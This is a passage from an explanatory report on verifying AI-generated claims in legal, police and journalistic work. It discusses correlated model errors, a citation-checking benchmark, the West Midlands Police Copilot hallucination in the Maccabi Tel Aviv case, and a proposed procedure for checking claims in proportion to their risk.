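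In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. This agreement was higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer errors, but a second model may miss a larger share of those that remain.

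Even checking with a different type of model may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models and ordinary language models made correlated errors when grading work against set criteria, and that combining them brought only small gains. But in Demir's test on court citations, requiring the two types to agree roughly halved the wrong citations. Investigators therefore have to measure the benefit on their own task.

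In Demir and Canbaz's test, 290 claims misled at least three of the seven models, but only eight misled all seven. This supports their suggestion that using several models together would catch more errors. But if the models had erred independently, their accuracy rates imply that probably no claim would have misled all seven.

The two models are most likely to make the same mistake when it has a common cause. Both may have learned a popular error in training, or both may receive a search result that mixes up the two Helen Pryces. In the second case, even an accurate model from another company could not detect the mix-up.

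One check can prove that two models share an error without anyone knowing the right answer. It gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "The payment came before the email" and "The payment came after the email". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because at least one of the claims must be false. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent.

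### A test on court citations

The most detailed test of checkers for legal citations is LePhantomCite, which Liu and colleagues built from their five types of citation error. Of its 1,300 excerpts, 1,000 come from appeal briefs that lawyers filed before 2022, and the researchers inserted errors into half of these. The other 300 are model-written statements of what a case decided. The checkers were agents that could search CourtListener and the web and read court opinions. The researchers scored them on 390 of the excerpts.

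| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Share of errors found* | | | |
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |
| *Overall* | | | |
| Recall | 84.4% | 66.9% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 16.9% | 76.1% |
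| F1 | 55.0% | 27.0% | 68.8% |

(The paper prints an impossible margin of error beside the 3.6 per cent, but Claude Code's overall recall implies a similarly low figure.)

The perfect scores for non-existent citations may overstate accuracy on real briefs. The researchers made these citations from series of law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". Invented citations in real briefs often name a real series, which makes them harder to spot.

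F1 combines precision and recall into one score, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), and is low if either of them is low. GPT-5's precision therefore follows from its other two scores:

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) = 0.41

This agrees with the 40.8 per cent that Liu and colleagues report. The figure is the share of flagged passages that were correct, meaning that the passage contained the altered text or lay within it. About six in ten of GPT-5's flags were therefore false alarms.

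In ordinary work, a higher proportion of flags would probably be false alarms, because the test contains unusually many errors: 1,107 of its 4,499 citations, or 25 per cent, were faulty. The next table estimates the checkers' results on 1,000 citations if errors were rarer. It assumes that each flag concerns one citation and that the checkers catch errors and raise false alarms at the same rates as in the test. GPT-5's rate was about 40 false alarms per 100 genuine citations.

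| Citations with an error | Errors GPT-5 finds | GPT-5's false alarms | GPT-5's precision | Claude Code's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (as in the test) | 208 | 301 | 41% | 76% |
| 10% | 84 | 360 | 19% | 52% |
| 5% | 42 | 380 | 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 8 | 396 | 2% | 9% |

If 1 per cent of 1,000 citations were wrong, a lawyer using GPT-5 would have to check about 400 flagged citations to find eight errors. The lawyer could skip the other 600 or so, but one or two of them would be wrong. Claude Code would raise far fewer false alarms but miss about four of the ten errors. These estimates are rough because one citation can produce several flags.

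### When the checker lacks the data

Some of these errors came from missing data. Of the 132 genuine citations that CourtListener lacked, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 per cent as false and GPT-5 flagged 25 per cent. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 from other sources, such as later opinions that cited the same case, and left 33 undecided.

Wrong page numbers were hard to find for a similar reason. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, so even a checker that reasoned perfectly could not tell from such a copy whether a passage was on page 511 or 514.

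GPT-5 also missed errors because it ran out of steps. The researchers limited it to 30 steps per excerpt, and it had not finished checking 36.7 per cent of the errors it missed when it reached that limit. It often wasted steps repeating searches that had already failed. Half of the excerpts contained no more than two citations, so a full brief with hundreds of citations would need many more steps.

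Registers of people and companies have the same gaps. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *KEA Explain*, compared graphs of model-written biographies with Wikidata. Their checker found more of the false sentences than two earlier methods but also raised more false alarms. They suggest the extra false alarms arose because Wikidata lacked some of the more obscure entities. Investigators often deal with small firms and private individuals, so they should expect many false alarms from a general database. A national company register would be a better place to look up Tarn Freight.

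In Demir and Canbaz's test, by contrast, the models had the full decision, so the errors came from how they read it. An investigator can tell whether a checker lacked a document or misread what it had by supplying the missing document and running the check again. If the result is then right, the checker needed more data, and a better model might not have helped.

A checker should therefore report "source not available" separately from "source does not support the claim". In the Aldermouth case, even a complete company register might list only directors and owners, so finding no family tie there would not show whether Helen and Martin Pryce are related. A better model would not change that. The journalist would have to look for birth or marriage records.

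## How people and institutions check the output

After software flags doubtful claims, a person has to decide which stay in the draft. In most organisations a manager then approves the result. In October 2025 senior officers at West Midlands Police approved a report that mentioned a football match that never took place.

### The match that never took place

The Birmingham club Aston Villa was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The city council ran a safety advisory group, where police, councillors and others advised on public safety at events. The police recommended barring the visiting supporters, largely because of disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. The Home Secretary later asked Sir Andy Cooke, then Chief Inspector of Constabulary, to examine the evidence for this recommendation. He gave his preliminary findings in a letter of 14 January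 2026, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026).

In a written report given to the group on 24 October, the force stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. A police interviewee told the inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

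The group had already advised on 16 October that Maccabi's supporters should get no tickets, so the false match did not cause the original decision. It could still have affected what happened next. The group's chair had asked for the report so that members could reconsider the question, and the ban stayed in place.

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and attributes only the false match to AI.

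| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023. | There was no such match. |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers. | Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli armed forces. | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact. |
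| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities. | Fans had targeted individuals, not residential areas. |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags. | Official reports record three incidents involving flags. |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers. | An official report mentions one assault on one driver. |
| They threw members of the public into the river. | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group. |
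| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries. | One officer suffered hearing loss. |

The canal claim reverses who did what to whom, and the figure of 5,000 belongs to a different event. Language models and people both make these kinds of error when they link people and events. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, later described the 5,000 figure to MPs as a "professional assumption". The force had reviewed the official Dutch reports, which gave the correct account of the canal and the injured officer.

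A parliamentary inquiry then found that AI had played a larger part. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some of the force's main claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. A letter that the force sent to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the first decision, included some information from an AI search. The committee does not identify which statements came from AI. The officers who briefed the group on 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, but Cooke points out that the commanders would have had them in mind when they made their recommendation. Copilot may therefore have influenced the first decision, even though the invented match did not.

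Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief, had affected both the recommendation and how strongly the force argued for it. Seven of the eight inaccuracies made the disorder or the fans look worse. He found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part. Confirmation bias also weakens review, because colleagues who already expect trouble from a group of fans have little reason to question a claim that the fans caused it.

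The force's intelligence unit should have validated the material, but some of it never went through the unit, whose commander had no part in preparing the report. The advisory group did not make up for this. According to the Home Affairs Committee, its members accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that they had to ask for more justification afterwards. That request gave the police a reason to look for support for a decision the group had already made, and the police's written report contained far more material than their briefings.

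It then took months to establish where the false match had come from. On 24 November the policing minister, Jones (2025), wrote to ask the force where its intelligence came from. A week later Guildford told MPs the match had come from "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in writing on 12 January. The committee accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence, although others in the force knew by then. An officer had also thrown away his handwritten notes of a call with the Dutch police, so the inspectors could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said.

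Guildford stepped down in January, as the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026) reports. In August the Independent Office for Police Conduct, or IOPC, announced that it was investigating him, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer. (Its statement describes the briefing of 24 October as having "underpinned" the ban, but the group had first advised the ban eight days earlier.)

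The final inspection report followed in September. It calls on chief constables to set up robust quality checks on intelligence and risk assessments prepared with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also calls for new guidance for safety advisory groups by the end of 2026. Under this guidance, members should declare any use of AI, and a person should always verify the output.

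### What reviewers compare the draft with

A reader who finds a draft reasonable has checked only that it is plausible, and language models can make false statements plausible. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer, argues in Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) that checking for plausibility is a weaker safeguard than comparing the text with the underlying evidence. Senior approval does not replace that comparison. The top of the force approved the West Midlands report, and a Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed a decision to prosecute a child even though the written record of the decision cited a case that did not exist.

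Citations and highlighted passages make it easier to compare output with its source, but they may also make reviewers less careful. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) cites a 2021 study of legal experts who edited document summaries. Features such as highlighted source text increased the experts' trust and reduced their editing time. These measures don't show whether the experts found the evidence faster or checked less because they trusted the summary more. A better test would be to plant errors in the summaries and count how many the experts caught with and without highlighting.

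Farzi and colleagues built a prototype to help lawyers review summaries of depositions, which are transcripts of sworn testimony given before a trial. A language model first extracts a list of facts from the transcript, each with its page and line numbers. A model then marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary, and checks whether the summary's citations support its statements. The lawyer, who can click on a fact to open the testimony, decides what to change. The prototype can also show two summaries side by side and highlight the facts that appear in only one.

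In one example, a summary states that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited testimony gives the sum but does not mention life insurance, so the prototype marks the citation as insufficient. A lawyer who only searched the transcript for "$10 million" would have found it and might have accepted the citation.

The prototype's list of missing facts may be its most useful feature, since an omission leaves nothing in the summary for a reviewer to look up. But a model writes that list, so the list will leave out any missing fact the model overlooks. The prototype also uses Anthropic models both to write the summaries and to evaluate them, so the writing and evaluating models may make the same mistakes. Farzi and colleagues demonstrated the prototype but did not measure whether lawyers caught more errors with it. Nextpoint, where Lewis works, supported the project with a gift.

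Without such help, a reviewer has to read the whole transcript to find what a summary omits. The nine transcripts in the prototype average about 3,760 lines, or 150 pages at 25 lines a page. Checking what the summary does contain is quicker but can still take up much of the time the model saved. Suppose a model saves an officer 90 minutes on a statement with 30 claims. The officer still saves half an hour if each claim takes two minutes to check, but nothing if each takes three.

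A police pilot suggests another drawback. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that AI-written witness statements were less readable on average than those written by officers, and that hallucinations occurred in the first phase. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), discussing what appears to be the same evaluation in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, note that the human and AI reports were not based on the same data, so some of the difference in readability may come from differences between the cases.

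### Rules for police and witnesses

Police forces in England and Wales began using commercial AI tools for court statements before anyone had fully assessed them. *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, an IBTimes UK article that draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, intervened in some cases to stop this. PoliceAI is a national centre that opened on 10 June 2026 with £75 million over three years, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council announcement *New AI centre to free up frontline time*. Murray said that technology used in criminal justice must be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt". The reports describe a pause on some uses until forces have properly assessed the tools.

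A stricter rule on Copilot followed in August. The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) announces an online course that tells officers not to use Copilot to create, edit or review evidential material without specific approval. For other work, they must check the output before relying on it and remain accountable for it. The course takes about ten minutes, and the announcement gives no evidence of its effect. The rule might not have covered the West Midlands report either, because it was written to advise a safety group and was not evidence for a trial.

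A ban also has little effect if nobody notices a breach. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot at West Midlands Police was unauthorised and that the chief constable did not initially know about it. The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, but it would still need a way to detect its use.

*R v Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal decided in September 2026, shows why a record of the prompt matters. A police officer had uploaded a victim's interview to Copilot and asked for a personal statement that would put the offence in a higher sentencing category. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, quote the officer's instruction that the statement should "make a judge or reader weep". The statement drew on what the victim had said, so comparing it with the interview might not have revealed the problem, but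 the prompt showed the officer's purpose.

The other case is a criminal investigation in Derbyshire, where a detective allegedly told a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions. According to Police Professional, this has led to a review of several rape convictions. In June, *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence* (Beschizza, 2026) reported that police had made no arrest. Nobody had been charged by late August.

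In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, recommended that witnesses in civil cases sign a declaration that AI had not generated or influenced the content of their evidence. *Поліцейський з Англії попросив ШІ написати показання так, щоб суддя заплакав* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, describes the proposal, drawing on reporting by the *Guardian*. Such a declaration would deter some people and make it easier to punish those who lie. But it depends on witnesses knowing how their statements were prepared, and the victim in *Gibson* may not have known about the officer's prompt.

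It is unclear whether penalties change behaviour. Courts have sanctioned lawyers since 2023, and Charlotin's count of court decisions has kept growing, but the count cannot show what would have happened without the sanctions. A useful study would compare error rates in similar filings before and after a court introduced a rule, and use courts without such a rule as a comparison.

Police will soon have much more AI output to check. The government announcement *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* describes a pilot that automatically summarises digital evidence and could expand to all forces in 2027. PoliceAI is also piloting tools that prepare case files, with a national rollout planned for the same year.

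### How much checking a claim deserves

Nobody can check every claim as thoroughly as an accusation of murder, so the effort should depend on the harm an error would do. A check is worth its cost if

p × q × H > c

where p is the probability that the claim is wrong, q is the probability that the check would catch the error, H is the harm if the error got through, and c is the cost of the check in the same units as the harm.

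Suppose that 2 per cent of claims are wrong and that a check catches 80 per cent of the errors. If a wrong invoice date would take two hours to correct later, a check is worth up to 0.02 × 0.8 × 2 hours, or about two minutes. If a false accusation would lead to 500 hours of complaints, corrections and legal work, a check is worth up to eight hours, before counting the harm to the person accused. Inferences are worth more checking time than this calculation gives, because they are more likely to be wrong than facts copied from a register.

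The procedure below applies this principle. It is a proposal based on the failures described above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Record the source of each claim as it enters the draft. If a model supplied it, keep the prompt and the full output. Guildford gave MPs two wrong explanations of the false match, and only the prompt showed what the officer in *Gibson* had wanted.
2. Look up every person, organisation, event and legal authority in a source other than the draft. A list of past fixtures would have exposed the West Ham match in minutes.
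3. Open the cited document and read the text around the passage. Confirm who did what to whom, when, and who said so. This would have caught the reversed claim about the canal.
4. Ask whoever supplied the information to confirm the wording, if confidentiality allows. Dutch police disputed parts of the West Midlands account when the *Sunday Times* asked them about it, and the force could have asked them first.
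5. Give the documents to a second person who has not read the draft, and ask what they show. Someone who reads the accusation first may look only for support. The reason for this step is Cooke's finding of confirmation bias, not an experiment on reviewers.
6. Have the second person look for evidence that favours the accused, including in documents that the draft does not cite. Then put the accusation to the accused, unless doing so would endanger someone or the investigation.
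7. Before approving the draft, the manager should open the source for each accusation and record who checked it. Otherwise, a signature shows only that the manager has seen the draft.
8. If an error turns up later, correct every document that repeated it. West Midlands Police based its main media messages on the report of 24 October, so the report's inaccuracies also misled the public.

The table shows how far to go with different claims in the Aldermouth file. Step 8 applies to all of them.

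| Harm if the claim is false | Example | Checks before use |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has to correct a detail. | The council paid the invoice on 27 June. | Record the source and compare the date with the payment record. |
| The journalist follows a bad lead. | "PRYCE" in the payment reference means Martin Pryce. | Also read the whole record, and label the claim as an inference. |
| A named person loses their job or reputation. | Helen Pryce hid a family tie to a supplier. | Complete all the steps. |
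| Somebody faces prosecution or loses their liberty. | Helen Pryce took a bribe. | Complete all the steps, and have a lawyer compare the evidence with each element of the offence. |

Leaving out something true can also cause harm. Calder and colleagues identify 17 risks of using language models in policing and divide their effects into cases that wrongly go ahead and cases that wrongly stop. A detail that a model adds to a witness statement could make a weak case look strong enough to charge. In a strong case, the defence could use such a detail to discredit a truthful witness. Reviewers therefore need to check additions that help the prosecution even when they believe the suspect is guilty.

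They also need to do this before the case reaches court. Magistrates' courts, which have no jury, conclude over 90 per cent of criminal cases in England and Wales. Magistrates who rule a statement inadmissible must then disregard it when deciding whether the defendant is guilty, but Calder and colleagues warn that it could still influence them.

In the Aldermouth case, the journalist would complete every step, including asking Helen Pryce herself, before publishing that Pryce hid a family tie. If Pryce denied the tie and no record confirmed it, the journalist would have to remove the claim from the article.
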